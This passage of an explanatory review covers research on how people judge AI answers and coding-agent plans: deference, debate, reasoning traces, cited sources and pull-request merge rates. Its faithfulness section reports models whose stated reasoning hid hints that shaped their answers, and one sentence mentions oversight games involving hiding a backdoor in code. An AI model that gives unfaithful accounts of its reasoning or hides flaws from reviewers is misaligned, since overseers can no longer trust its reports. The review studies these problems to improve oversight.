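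The suggested questions did not help. People who received them got 73 per cent right and the others got 74 per cent (p = 0.19). Experts examined the suggestions for the twelve questions that GPT-4 got wrong and thought only 39 per cent were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. Another ten people researched the questions without any AI answer and got 73 per cent right. Their scores ranged from 50 to 90 per cent, while the scores of people who had seen GPT-4's answers clustered much more closely around GPT-4's own score of 75 per cent. The two best of these ten scored higher than all 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers.

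Doing their own research made participants more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones, although confidence in wrong answers rose less. One participant, whose research had come nowhere near an answer, wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided". Others found nothing that contradicted the AI's answer and took that as confirmation. Confidence in wrong answers still rose in the second wave of 39 participants, when Recchia and colleagues offered a $15 bonus for each right answer.

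Some increase in confidence is reasonable when a reviewer finds nothing that contradicts an answer, even if the answer is wrong. Suppose she thinks an answer has a 75 per cent chance of being right, and knows that she would find a contradiction for 40 per cent of wrong answers and 5 per cent of right ones. Her confidence should rise to 83 per cent if she finds none and fall to 27 per cent if she finds one. Her average confidence in wrong answers should therefore fall to about 60 per cent. The participants' average confidence in wrong answers rose, so they probably gave too much weight to whatever agreed with the AI. Recchia and colleagues called this *confirmation bias*, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. But only twelve questions had wrong answers, and the sources that people could easily find may have been misleading on those.

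Both experiments used only questions that were hard for the participants, so they show that people defer when checking is hard, but not that people defer more as checking gets harder. Recchia and colleagues acknowledged that the bias might be weaker where judging is easier, for example among experts.

### Visible mistakes and hidden ones

An experiment with a coding agent comes closer to varying the difficulty of checking. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete Python tasks with an agent. Sometimes its code was correct, sometimes it contained a defect that the automatic checks missed, and sometimes the checks visibly failed. People readily identified the faulty code when a check failed, but they often overlooked the defects that the checks had missed, while feeling highly confident. Some ran only generic tests that could not have exposed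 the defect, and others saw evidence of it but misread it.

This setting is the most like the engineer's, and people deferred to the AI without realising it. They did check the code, but they took a passed check as proof that it was correct. A failed check makes code easier to judge, but it also tells people that something is wrong. The experiment therefore shows that people respond to failed checks, but not how they would treat plans that are easy or hard to evaluate when neither kind fails one.

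People may also judge an AI less harshly for mistakes they could have made themselves. In *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation*, Müller (2025) showed 33 members of the public 48 short sequences of photographs of people near railway tracks. Müller had added red patches to mark the people an AI had supposedly detected. Participants rated the AI from 0 to 100, giving it 95.0 when it had found everyone, 66.2 when it had missed people who were hard to see, and 53.9 when it had missed people in plain sight.

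If reviewers of plans behave the same way, they will punish faults in easy plans more than equally serious faults in hard ones. Suppose the patch misspells the name of a field in the order database, while the redesign loses an order whenever two servers update it at the same moment. The engineer sees the spelling mistake at once and marks the patch down. She may never find the fault in the redesign, and if a colleague points it out, she may excuse it because anyone could have missed it. Müller tested only whether people excuse such faults, not whether they fail to notice them, because participants saw the original photographs alongside the marked ones and could usually spot what the AI had missed.

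The 12-point difference is also weaker evidence of forgiveness than it looks, because people who are hard to see are often far from the train, where missing them is less dangerous. Danger affected the ratings more than anything else Müller measured. When the AI missed someone who was hard to see, ratings averaged 36.3 if the person was on the track close to the train and 81.9 if the person was far away and clear of the track, even though Müller had told participants that the AI could not assess danger. An engineer who discovered that the redesign lost orders would probably not excuse it just because the fault was subtle.

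When the AI found everyone, participants gave it no extra credit for finding people who were hard to see. They also rated a flawed sequence lower as a whole than they rated its ten images on average (66.2 against 74.5 for misses that were hard to see, and 53.9 against 69.0 for obvious ones). A reviewer who notices a faulty step may therefore judge a plan more harshly if she gives one verdict on the whole plan than if she scores each step and averages the scores.

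### Believing an answer without being able to prove it

A small survey asked people directly about the difference between trusting an answer and being able to check it. Huemmer, Shyiramunda and colleagues (2025), in *On the Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Human Problem-Solving*, gave 23 people at a German university campus four problems, and asked whether they had consulted ChatGPT, whether they thought the answer was right and whether they could prove it:

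| Problem | Believed the AI's answer was right | Said they could prove it |
|---|---|---|
| 20 per cent of 150 | 100.0% | 90.9% |
| Identifying a right-angled triangle | 93.8% | 81.0% |
| Probability over two dependent draws | 88.2% | 71.4% |
| Most profitable mix of two products | 93.8% | 80.0% |

Participants' belief in the answer exceeded their ability to prove it on every problem. The gap grew from 9 points on the first problem to 17 on the third, then narrowed to 14 on the fourth, which participants most often rated as complex.

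These gaps are unreliable because the sample is tiny and the reporting is inconsistent. Huemmer and colleagues described both columns as covering people who had consulted ChatGPT, but only one person had done so for the first problem, and a group of one cannot produce a figure of 90.9 per cent. The two columns probably describe different groups. They also reported a gap of 80.8 points between belief and actual accuracy on the fourth problem, using an accuracy of 13.0 per cent, but elsewhere they gave the accuracy as 47.8 per cent, which would make the gap 46 points.

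When asked about AI answers in general, 47.8 per cent of participants said that all answers to simple problems were correct, but only 4.5 per cent said the same for complex problems. People seem to have been sceptical about AI answers to complex problems in general, yet about nine in ten believed the particular answer they were shown. If that holds in larger samples, how far engineers say they trust a coding agent will be a poor guide to what they approve.

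### Helping people check

In *debate*, one of the main proposals for scalable oversight, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person decides between them. Proponents hope that each side will expose the mistakes in the other's argument. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate in experiments with a total of 507 people, on scientific and technological topics unfamiliar to most of the public. Each person chose between two statements, then either read a debate or questioned a single AI adviser, and then chose again. About half started with a false belief about the topic.

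| Help received | Right before | Right after | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate between two AIs | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.028 |
| One AI adviser arguing for one answer | 51.25% | 48.75% | 1.0 |
| Debate, with a weighted vote among several people | 45.8% | 65.3% | 0.028 |

Reading a debate helped people revise wrong beliefs, while a single adviser did not. But the people who read a debate started with lower scores and had more room to improve. The percentages are consistent with groups of about 92 people for debate and 80 for the adviser. With groups that small, a final score of 57.6 per cent is not clearly better than guessing. Carro and colleagues also assigned the adviser to argue for the right answer in some runs and the wrong one in others. The comparison therefore doesn't show that debate beats asking a good AI for its own answer, the standard that Recchia and colleagues want such methods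 to meet.

These results are not broken down by difficulty. Confidence is the nearest substitute, since people who find a question hard to judge should feel less sure of their first answer. Less confident people gained more from the debate. That is encouraging for hard plans, but unsure people also change their minds more easily, so their larger gain may be weak evidence of how well they judged the arguments.

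Other research is less encouraging. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites earlier findings that larger models write output that is harder to criticise, though they are also better critics. It also describes a study of four games, including debate and hiding a backdoor in code, in which oversight succeeded less often as the supervised system grew stronger.

### When people reject and when they defer

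The engineer in the earlier worked example approved 45 of 50 good easy plans and 10 of 50 bad ones. Suppose she treats easy plans in the same way but cannot judge hard plans at all. Her selection gap then depends on whether she rejects them or defers:

| Response to hard plans | Good hard plans approved | Bad hard plans approved | Gap among good plans | Gap among bad plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
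| Rejects them all | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 90 points in favour of easy plans | 20 points in favour of easy plans |
| Defers on them all | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 10 points in favour of hard plans | 80 points in favour of hard plans |

How often people defer to AI should depend heavily on whether they can refuse to choose. In both of Recchia and colleagues' experiments, participants who rejected the AI's answer had to back the other one, which was right only a quarter of the time. They had no cautious option, whereas an engineer with a veto can reject a plan without backing another. The high rates of deference in forced-choice experiments therefore probably overstate how often reviewers would approve plans they can't judge.

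Adding a safe option to the same questions would test whether people defer to the AI only because they have to give an answer. If a right answer pays $15 and a wrong one pays nothing, copying an AI that is right 75 per cent of the time earns $11.25 on average. A participant who can't check the AI's answer should therefore decline to answer if declining pays $13, and defer if it pays $5. If people still deferred when declining paid $13, the forced choice would not fully explain their deference.

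With a veto, the engineer's best response depends on what failure would do and on how much she trusts the agent. Suppose a good redesign would save 10 days of work, a bad one would cost 30 days, and rejecting it would change nothing. Approving it unread is worthwhile only if its chance of being good is above 30 ÷ (10 + 30) = 75 per cent. A complete check would reveal whether the redesign is good, but it takes time:

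| Chance that the redesign is good | Cost of a failure | Worth checking if it takes less than | Best response if checking takes longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30 days | 3 days | Approve it unread |
| 60% | 30 days | 6 days | Reject it |
| 60% | 2 days | 0.8 days | Approve it unread |

The effort of checking determines whether a reviewer checks a plan, but not whether she accepts or rejects it unchecked. Harder checking leads her to accept more plans if she trusts the agent or can easily undo a failure, and to reject more if she has doubts and a failure would be serious. The model by Zhu and colleagues, in which being harder to check never improves a plan's chances of approval, covers only the second case.

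Rejection is also less attractive when leaving things alone does harm. If the double charges would cost the company 10 days of refunds that even a faulty redesign would prevent, the redesign needs only a 50 per cent chance of success, rather than 75 per cent, to justify approving it unread. Rejecting when in doubt is therefore safe only where the current situation is safe.

Most of the evidence that people respond to these conditions is self-reported. Before their coding experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular AI users, who described checking less when they were in a hurry, when little was at stake, or when the AI had done well before. One said they would not use AI output directly for a high-priority task. Another described checking a system's work at first, then leaving it to work on its own once it had proved reliable.

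That trust is risky when the agent starts proposing a different type of plan. An engineer who has seen fifty of its patches work has good evidence about its patches. If she approves its first redesign unread because of that record, she is applying a success rate from checkable plans to a plan she can't check.

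## What changes when reviewers can read the AI's reasoning

Suppose the agent sends its redesign with twelve pages of stated reasoning about how it traced the double charges, which other fixes it considered, and why it expects no order to go missing. The pages might help the engineer check the redesign faster, or they might only make her more confident in it.

If the AI's reasoning makes plans easier to check, a reviewer who reads it will approve more of the good plans that are hard to evaluate and no more of the bad ones, so her sensitivity (her ability to tell good plans from bad) will rise. If the reasoning mainly persuades her, she will approve more of both, and only her criterion (how readily she approves plans) will change.

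The earlier redesign has a 60 per cent chance of being good. It would save 10 days if good and lose 30 if bad, and is worth checking only if that takes less than 6 days. If checking takes 8 days, the reviewer should reject it unread. If the AI's reasoning led her straight to the few places where an order could go missing, checking might take only 3 days. She would then study the redesign and approve it only if it was good. But if the reasoning only raised her confidence to 80 per cent, she would approve the redesign unread, because that seems worthwhile above 75 per cent. Since only 60 per cent of such redesigns are good, each of these approvals would lose her 6 days on average.

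Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) argued in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh the effort of engaging with an explanation against the benefit. In five experiments, 731 people solved mazes with help from a simulated AI. Overreliance varied with the difficulty of the maze, the difficulty of the explanation and the money at stake. On this account, an explanation reduces overreliance only if checking it takes less effort than doing the task, which may be why many earlier experiments found no benefit. Mazes suit explanations well, because finding the exit can take a long time but anyone can see whether a suggested route crosses a wall. Twelve pages of reasoning about a redesign are harder to check, because a step can sound right and be wrong.

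### Traces, summaries and explanations written afterwards

An AI's stated reasoning can take several forms. A reasoning trace is the text a model produces on the way to an answer, and a summary condenses that text. An explanation is written afterwards to justify the answer, and may come from a different model. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, point out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic seem to show users summaries rather than the traces.

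They compared all of these forms in an experiment with high school graduates. Each participant saw eight maths, physics and chemistry problems from a very demanding Indian engineering entrance exam, along with answers from DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model. Four of the eight answers were right. Participants judged whether each answer was correct and earned $0.25 for every good judgement. About 25 people saw the answers alone, and four groups of similar size saw one kind of text as well: the full trace, a summary of it, an explanation of why the answer was right, or a pair of arguments for and against the answer. The last two columns of the table follow from the acceptance rates:

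| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 | −0.39 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 | −0.22 |
| Explanation for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 | −0.42 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 | −0.19 |

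Palod and colleagues draw a sharper contrast than their figures support. They concluded that traces and one-sided explanations persuade people without informing them, and that only the paired arguments helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. But people who read full traces accepted 15 percentage points more of the right answers and no more of the wrong ones, which is close to the first prediction. Their overall accuracy was 60.4 per cent, the same as for people who read the paired arguments. The evidence for persuasion is strongest for the one-sided explanation, because people who read it accepted more right answers and more wrong ones, but even there the rise was larger for right answers.

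None of these differences is well established. The gain in sensitivity from reading traces is 0.42, with a standard error of about 0.26, and the gain from the paired arguments is slightly smaller, so the experiment doesn't settle either prediction. Whichever kind of help people had, they still accepted around half of the wrong answers. If accepting a wrong answer did three times as much harm as rejecting a right one, all five groups would have done more harm than someone who rejected everything.

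After each judgement, participants said whether the reasoning had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They had accepted 87 per cent of the answers whose reasoning they called helpful, and judged 56 per cent of those answers correctly. When they called the reasoning unhelpful, they had accepted 36 per cent of the answers and judged 67 per cent correctly. Finding the reasoning helpful is evidently a poor sign of judging well, though some people may have called it unhelpful because they had just rejected its conclusion.

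### Showing people the source

An engineer could also ask for evidence instead of reasoning, such as the lines of code that handle a late payment. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, compared the two approaches on a simpler task. They used AI to extract five details, such as where a study took place and what it found, from each of three news articles about threatened animals. They then replaced 30 per cent of the answers with plausible wrong ones and asked 162 people to judge the answers. One group could open the whole article, another saw the three paragraphs whose wording best matched the answer, and the third saw an explanation by a language model.

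People with the explanation took 25 seconds per answer, compared with 33 for those with the paragraphs and 46 for those with the article. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly. But the groups made very different mistakes, as the following estimates show. They come from each group's overall accuracy and acceptance rate, given that 70 per cent of the answers were right:

| What people saw | Overall accuracy | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c |
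|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole article | 85.7% | 91% | 26% | 1.97 | −0.35 |
| Three paragraphs | 83.1% | 84% | 19% | 1.87 | −0.07 |
| Explanation | 80.8% | 98% | 60% | 1.83 | −1.15 |

Sensitivity was nearly the same in all three groups, but the people with explanations were far more willing to say yes. This matches the second prediction, and the pattern is much clearer than anything in the exam experiment. People would also struggle to notice it in themselves, since average confidence was between 4.1 and 4.2 out of 5 in every group, even though one group missed well over half of the errors and another missed about a quarter.

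The design probably exaggerates the effect. Irons and colleagues told participants that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct, but they had actually asked the model to justify the answer. It sometimes argued against wrong answers despite this instruction. Participants in this group also could not open the article, so trusting the explanation was sensible given what they knew. The engineer, by contrast, knows that the agent is arguing for its own plan, and she can open the files.

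To explain their results, Irons and colleagues drew on older automation research, which found that software tends to help people when it gathers information but makes them worse at catching its errors when it recommends a decision. An earlier experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2025) fits this finding. As Palod and colleagues summarise it, explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, whereas sources made them rely less on wrong ones.

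People who saw only a three-paragraph excerpt rejected about 16 per cent of the right answers, while people who had the whole article rejected 9 per cent. Some people who saw the excerpt seem to have rejected an answer when the excerpt didn't contain enough to show whether it was right. An engineer who sees only selected lines of the redesign might turn down a good plan for the same reason.

### When the reviewer knows something the AI does not

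Reviewers often have information that the AI lacks. The engineer may know, for example, that the warehouse system goes offline every Sunday night, which the agent could not have learned from the code. If reading the agent's reasoning makes her more willing to agree with its plan, she may give this knowledge too little weight.

In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) tested the effect of showing an AI's reasoning to people who played hiring managers. The 752 participants studied ten past decisions, then judged 40 candidates. For the first 20, they had the same information as the AI, which was each candidate's education and experience. For the other 20, they also had a rating of personality fit, which had more weight than either education or experience in the formula that determined the right answer. The AI never had this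 rating, and the researchers told participants so. For every candidate, participants made their own decision, saw the AI's recommendation and then decided again. Some participants saw none of the AI's reasoning, some saw a short version and some saw a long one.

| | No reasoning | Short reasoning | Long reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI, same information | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
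| Agreement with the AI, extra information | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Rise in accuracy with extra information | 18.2 points | 16.2 points | 15.0 points |

Participants with the extra information agreed with the AI less, as they should have, but the drop was smaller among those who read its reasoning. Those who read the reasoning also gained about 3 points less accuracy from the extra information. That figure overstates the harm. When participants knew no more than the AI, the AI was the better judge, and those who read its reasoning became slightly more accurate by deferring to it, which left them less room to improve in the second half. The effects are small but better established than those in the exam experiment, because Chen and colleagues had about 250 people in each group and 40 decisions from each person.

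Shortening the reasoning made no detectable difference to how often people agreed, so a company can't assume that a brief summary will be less persuasive than a long account. The task also didn't include any difficult plans, since each candidate was only two or three numbers.

Reasoning can also draw attention away from the plan. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) describes a test of AI advice on hospital shift plans. Participants welcomed the explanations, and eye tracking showed that they looked more at the explanation and less at the shift plan. Yet explanations did not significantly change how much advice they accepted or how confident they felt. Neither prediction fully explains this result. Participants seem to have read the explanation in place of some checking, without becoming more favourable to the advice. That does little harm unless the explanation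 leaves out something important about the plan, in which case it can do a good deal.

### Finding faults in the reasoning

A reviewer who reads an AI's reasoning carefully may find a mistake in it and reject the plan because of it. In *Critical or Compliant*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured how often people notice such mistakes. Each of 800 participants saw one picture with a short description of a social situation, an AI's verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable, and the AI's reasoning. Some of the reasoning was sound. In the rest, the researchers had removed an important step, inserted a contradiction or invented a detail.

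| Reasoning | Participants who reported an error | Agreement with the verdict (1–7) | Trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

People were fairly good at noticing contradictions and fabrications, and trusted the AI less when its reasoning contained them. They were much worse at noticing missing steps. Their sensitivity, adjusted for the errors they reported in sound reasoning, was about 0.75 for missing steps and 1.5 for contradictions. The engineer is therefore less likely to notice that the agent's twelve pages omit the case of two servers updating the same order than that two of the pages contradict each other. Missing steps were also the most common fault in unaltered reasoning from six AI models.

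Park and colleagues emphasised a different finding, that people who agree with a verdict tend to overlook flaws in the reasoning for it. Their evidence is a correlation of −0.29 between agreeing with the verdict and reporting an error. But finding an error is a good reason to disagree, so careful readers would produce a negative correlation too.

Confident wording, such as "definitely" or "without doubt", made people less likely to report an error. The estimated effect would lower a 50 per cent chance of reporting one to 38 per cent. The estimate covers both sound and flawed reasoning, so confident wording may have made people more reluctant to report errors in general rather than worse at finding them. It had no clear effect on agreement or trust. Because every participant saw some reasoning, the experiment can't show whether seeing it improves judgement, but it suggests that reviewers should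 look for gaps in the reasoning and ignore the agent's tone.

If ordinary reasoning is hard to check, a system could lay out its reasoning for the reader. In *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Schröppel (2026) had a language model divide its solutions to maths word problems into self-contained steps, each with its goal, assumptions and result. Readers could click on a step to see which earlier steps it relied on, and could correct a single step. He compared this format with ordinary step-by-step reasoning in a study of 80 people, each of whom checked two correct and two wrong solutions.

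Readers rated the new format easier to use (6.09 against 5.69 out of 7) and more useful (5.83 against 5.43). But they classified 62 per cent of the solutions correctly, compared with 68 per cent for readers of ordinary reasoning. That difference could easily be chance, and the results are compatible with anything from a loss of 17 percentage points to a gain of 5. Only 13 of the 37 people who read the new format identified at least one wrong solution, compared with 24 of the 43 who read ordinary reasoning. However, the two groups saw differently worded solutions, and some mistakes may have been subtler than others.

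The new solutions were about three times as long, because each step had to repeat its context. Schröppel suggested that the extra length may have cancelled out the benefit of clearer structure, as one would expect from the cost-benefit account. On school-level maths, reading a long solution can take more effort than working out the answer. Structured reasoning might do better on a redesign, where reviewers would otherwise spend days reading, but the experiment didn't include a task like that.

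### Screening real proposals

The experiment most similar to choosing between plans took place at MIT Solve, which runs competitions for ideas with a social benefit. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) covers 3,002 decisions by 228 evaluators on 48 real submissions. Some evaluators worked without AI, some saw an AI's recommendation to accept or reject, and some saw the same recommendation with a written rationale, which the researchers called a narrative. The D^3 Institute at Harvard, where several of the researchers work, describes the evaluators as 72 experts and 156 community members and the AI as GPT-4.

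Lane and colleagues reported in 2025 that evaluators made better decisions with AI help than alone, whether the AI gave only a recommendation or added a narrative explaining it. Evaluators with AI help were 19 per cent more likely to decide as the AI recommended, especially when it recommended rejection. Narratives made them follow the AI more but did not improve their decisions compared with recommendations alone. However, according to a newer abstract, which the research group TECHNIS published to announce a talk in November 2026, only recommendations without narratives improved decisions, and narratives substantially increased false rejections by discouraging people from overruling the AI when they should have.

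The team's account of overruling has also changed. An earlier working paper, *The Narrative AI Advantage* (2025), reported that reviewers overruled the AI's negative verdicts on objective criteria more often when they saw narratives. People could overrule the AI more on some criteria and less overall, but the change is a reason to treat the explanation cautiously. The finding that narratives did not improve on bare recommendations appears in both later abstracts.

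These results are compatible with the prediction that persuasive reasoning makes people approve more of the plans an AI proposes, because persuasion moves people towards whatever the AI recommends. At MIT Solve, the AI was judging other people's proposals and often argued against them, which can lower approval. A coding agent that explains its own redesign will normally argue for it, which should raise approval. If a company adds a second AI to review the agent's plans, and that AI writes convincing objections to anything unusual, engineers could become more likely to reject good redesigns.

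Lane and colleagues found evidence, which they called only suggestive, that narratives made reviewers more likely to reject promising but unconventional ideas. Nobody had carried out the ideas, so the researchers compared the reviewers' decisions with the opinions of independent experts. Those experts may mark down unconventional proposals, as evaluators seem to have done in the medical grant competition, so the number of good ideas lost could be higher or lower than this comparison indicates.

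### The effect on the selection gap

None of these studies measured how reading the AI's reasoning affects the selection gap. Most of the experiments did not vary difficulty, and the ones that did used answers rather than plans.

Irons and colleagues came nearest to testing this, in an exploratory analysis that compared simple and synthesized answers. Simple answers gave a single fact, such as the location of a study. Synthesized answers combined several parts of the article into a list or summary, such as the threats to an animal. People were less accurate and less confident about the synthesized answers, so these were harder to evaluate. People given explanations, the whole article or three paragraphs accepted similar proportions of the simple answers. Of the synthesized answers, people with explanations accepted the most and people with three paragraphs the fewest.

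If this carried over to plans, explanations would shift the selection gap towards hard plans, and short excerpts would shift it towards easy ones. The shift from explanations would be harmful because it would come mostly from reviewers accepting more bad plans. On synthesized answers, people who read explanations accepted more and were less accurate than people with the article, which is possible only if most of the additional acceptances were of wrong answers. Irons and colleagues thought people may have accepted the AI's answer to avoid the effort of checking it. But they had not planned this analysis in advance, and the two types of answer differed in more than difficulty, so the result needs a proper test before anyone relies on it.

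The exam experiment points the other way. Before seeing each answer, participants said whether they knew the solution, might find it with more time or could not solve the problem. This is a rough measure of how easily each person could evaluate an answer, and the table shows how often they judged correctly:

| What people saw | Knew the solution | Might find it with time | Could not solve it |
|---|---|---|---|
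| Answer alone | 80.0% | 47.4% | 46.7% |
| Full trace | 63.6% | 61.7% | 58.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 79.2% | 51.8% | 57.0% |
| Explanation for the answer | 76.9% | 61.0% | 51.2% |
| Arguments for and against | 61.5% | 64.0% | 56.7% |

When people could not see the AI's reasoning, they were 33 percentage points more accurate on problems whose solution they already knew than on problems they could not solve. With full reasoning traces, the difference was 5 points. The traces seem to have helped where people could not judge for themselves, which is consistent with the first prediction. They may also have confused people who already knew the solution, but those figures are uncertain because they may rest on few judgements. An accuracy of 61.5 per cent, for example, could come from 8 correct judgements out of 13.

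The published percentages combine right and wrong answers at each level of familiarity, so they don't show whether reasoning changed how often participants accepted the right ones. But Palod and colleagues recorded whether each answer was right, how familiar the problem was and whether the participant accepted the answer. They could estimate a selection gap for each kind of reasoning without recruiting anyone new, although with 25 people per group the estimates would be rough.

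### Whether the reasoning reflects what produced the plan

The engineer may also read the agent's reasoning to find out why it chose the redesign. This works only if the reasoning is *faithful*, meaning that it reports what actually influenced the output. Sensible reasoning can still be unfaithful, just as a manager can give good reasons for a decision made on other grounds.

Researchers test whether a model's stated reasoning is faithful by adding something that influences its answer and then checking whether the reasoning mentions it. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Miles Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave models sample questions in which the right answer was always the first option. The models became more likely to choose the first option on new questions, and their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern.

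Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran a similar test on newer models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They put hints into questions and examined the cases in which a model used the hint. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning in 25 per cent of these cases, and DeepSeek R1, the model that answered the exam problems, did so in 39 per cent. Developers have since replaced all of these models, and the rates may have risen or fallen. The tests also used short questions with planted hints, and a model that needs many steps to design a change to a payment system may have to write down more of what it relies on.

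Readers are poor judges of whether an explanation reflects how an AI reached its answer. In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, a different model wrote the one-sided explanations. It was given only the problem and R1's answer and told to explain why the answer was correct, so its explanations could not report how R1 had reached it. Yet participants said that these explanations helped them understand how the AI reached its answer in 83 per cent of cases, compared with 56.5 per cent for R1's own traces. Reviewers will probably feel better informed by an agent that writes a fresh justification for each plan than by one that shows its reasoning.

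How much unfaithful reasoning matters depends on how the engineer uses it. If the agent claims that a lock prevents two servers from changing the same order, she can test the lock, and the result is just as informative even if the lock played no part in the agent's choice. Unfaithful reasoning can therefore still make a plan easier to check. It becomes a problem when she treats the text as a record of what the agent considered, for example by assuming that the agent weighed the risk to stored orders because it wrote a paragraph about them.

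It's also a problem if the text leaves out the real reason for the plan. Suppose the company's instructions to the agent happen to praise an earlier redesign, and the agent proposes another one largely because of that remark. All twelve pages could be accurate, and close reading would not reveal the influence. The engineer could test for it as in the hint experiments, by deleting the remark, running the agent several more times, and seeing whether it now proposes the patch.

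## Code review records and surveys of reviewers

In an experiment, people judge AI output that a researcher has picked for them, whereas software projects record decisions made in ordinary work, and many more of them. On GitHub, a website where programmers develop code together, anyone who wants to change a project opens a *pull request*, which contains the proposed change and a description of it. The project's maintainers then either *merge* the change, which makes it part of the project, or close the request without merging it. Coding agents now open pull requests too. AIDev, probably the largest public record of people accepting and refusing AI proposals, holds 932,791 pull requests from five agents: OpenAI's Codex, GitHub's Copilot, Anthropic's Claude Code, Devin and Cursor.

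In a pull request, however, the agent has already written the code, so an engineer could run the redesign and its tests before deciding, which she couldn't do with only a plan. Any preference for proposals that are easy to evaluate may therefore be weaker in these records than in plan review.

Several studies use the 33,596 pull requests in AIDev that come from fairly popular projects. These requests date from late 2024 to the summer of 2025, before developers released far more capable agents.

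### Routine changes and short descriptions

Pinna, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing AI Coding Agents*, analysed 7,156 closed requests on which someone other than the creator had left a review or comment. Maintainers merged 69.3 per cent of them, but the rate varied widely with the type of change:

| Type of change | Merged |
|---|---|
| Chores (routine housekeeping) | 84.0% |
| Documentation | 82.1% |
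| Code style | 78.1% |
| Automated checks | 75.0% |
| Build settings | 72.5% |
| Restructuring existing code | 71.2% |
| New features | 66.1% |
| Bug fixes | 66.0% |
| Tests | 61.5% |
| Performance | 55.4% |

The order in the table only partly fits the idea that maintainers favour changes they can easily check. Documentation ranks high and performance ranks low, which fits, because most people can tell whether a paragraph of documentation is right, while a reviewer may need realistic traffic to tell whether a program has become faster. But bug fixes do no better than new features, although a reviewer can often check a fix by seeing whether the bug has gone. Tests are near the bottom, although anyone can run them. Perhaps tests are harder to judge than they look, because a test can pass without testing anything useful. But nobody measured how hard each type was to evaluate, and it is easy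 to invent a reason for any position in the table. Judging by the published standard deviation, the performance figure rests on only about 55 changes, which gives it a margin of error of around 13 points.

Pinna and colleagues called the type of task a dominant factor, because the 29-point range between task types exceeds the differences between agents in most categories. For bug fixes, though, the agents differ by more than 29 points. Maintainers merged 83.0 per cent of Codex's fixes, 80.4 per cent of Cursor's and 45.6 per cent of Devin's. That difference must come from something other than the type of task, such as the quality of the fixes or the habits of the projects that use each agent.

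A study of security work gives merge rates by size. Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Age of AI Teammates*, used the number of words in a request's description as their measure of size, because it was the only one available for every request:

| Length of description | Security changes merged | Other changes merged |
|---|---|---|
| Under 36 words | 86.4% | 84.6% |
| 36 to 69 words | 86.3% | 84.1% |
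| Over 69 words | 53.4% | 60.2% |
| All lengths | 61.5% | 77.3% |

Maintainers merged a much smaller share of security changes than of other changes. But three-quarters of the security changes had long descriptions, compared with 29 per cent of the others. If the security changes had had the same mix of description lengths as the others, maintainers would have merged about 77 per cent of each group. Description length therefore accounts for most of the gap that looks like suspicion of security work.

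The length of a description is a poor measure of how hard a change is to judge, because a long description may accompany a sprawling change or explain a small one well. Length also varies by agent. The median description of a security change was 42 words for Codex, 336 for Copilot and 421 for Claude Code. Codex wrote about two-thirds of all the requests, and maintainers merged about 86 per cent of its requests, compared with about 55 per cent of Copilot's and Devin's. Short descriptions may therefore go with high merge rates simply because Codex wrote most of them.

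Other research makes that an unlikely explanation for the whole pattern. According to Farrag (2026), in *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, Destefanis and colleagues related the size of the change itself to its chance of being merged, and found that larger changes did worse for every agent. Size is still a weak guide to any single decision. Siddiq and colleagues trained two models to predict rejections of security changes from simple features such as the length of the title and description. The models were right 58 and 61 per cent of the time, while always predicting a merge would have been right about 62 per cent of the time. (The comparison is a little harsh, because the training put extra weight on catching rejections.)

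### Why maintainers refuse changes

Watanabe, Li and colleagues (2025) made a more closely matched comparison in *On the Use of Agentic Coding*. They paired 567 pull requests that developers had created using Claude Code with 567 that the same developers had created without it in the same projects. Maintainers merged 83.8 per cent of those made with Claude Code and 91.0 per cent of those made without it.

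The agent's changes were probably harder to review. They added a median of 48 lines, compared with 24 for the human changes. In samples of merged requests, 39.9 per cent of the agent's served more than one purpose, compared with 12.2 per cent of the human ones. But the agent's changes may also have been worse, and the merge rates can't distinguish between the two explanations.

The researchers therefore read all 92 of the agent's rejected requests to find out why maintainers had refused them. In 59 cases nobody had given a reason. Among the other 33, the most common reason was that the team had solved the problem another way (11 cases). The next most common was that developers had opened the request only to run automatic checks (5). Maintainers rejected three because they were too large. One maintainer wrote, "Closing in favor of smaller, more focused PRs to make reviews more manageable."

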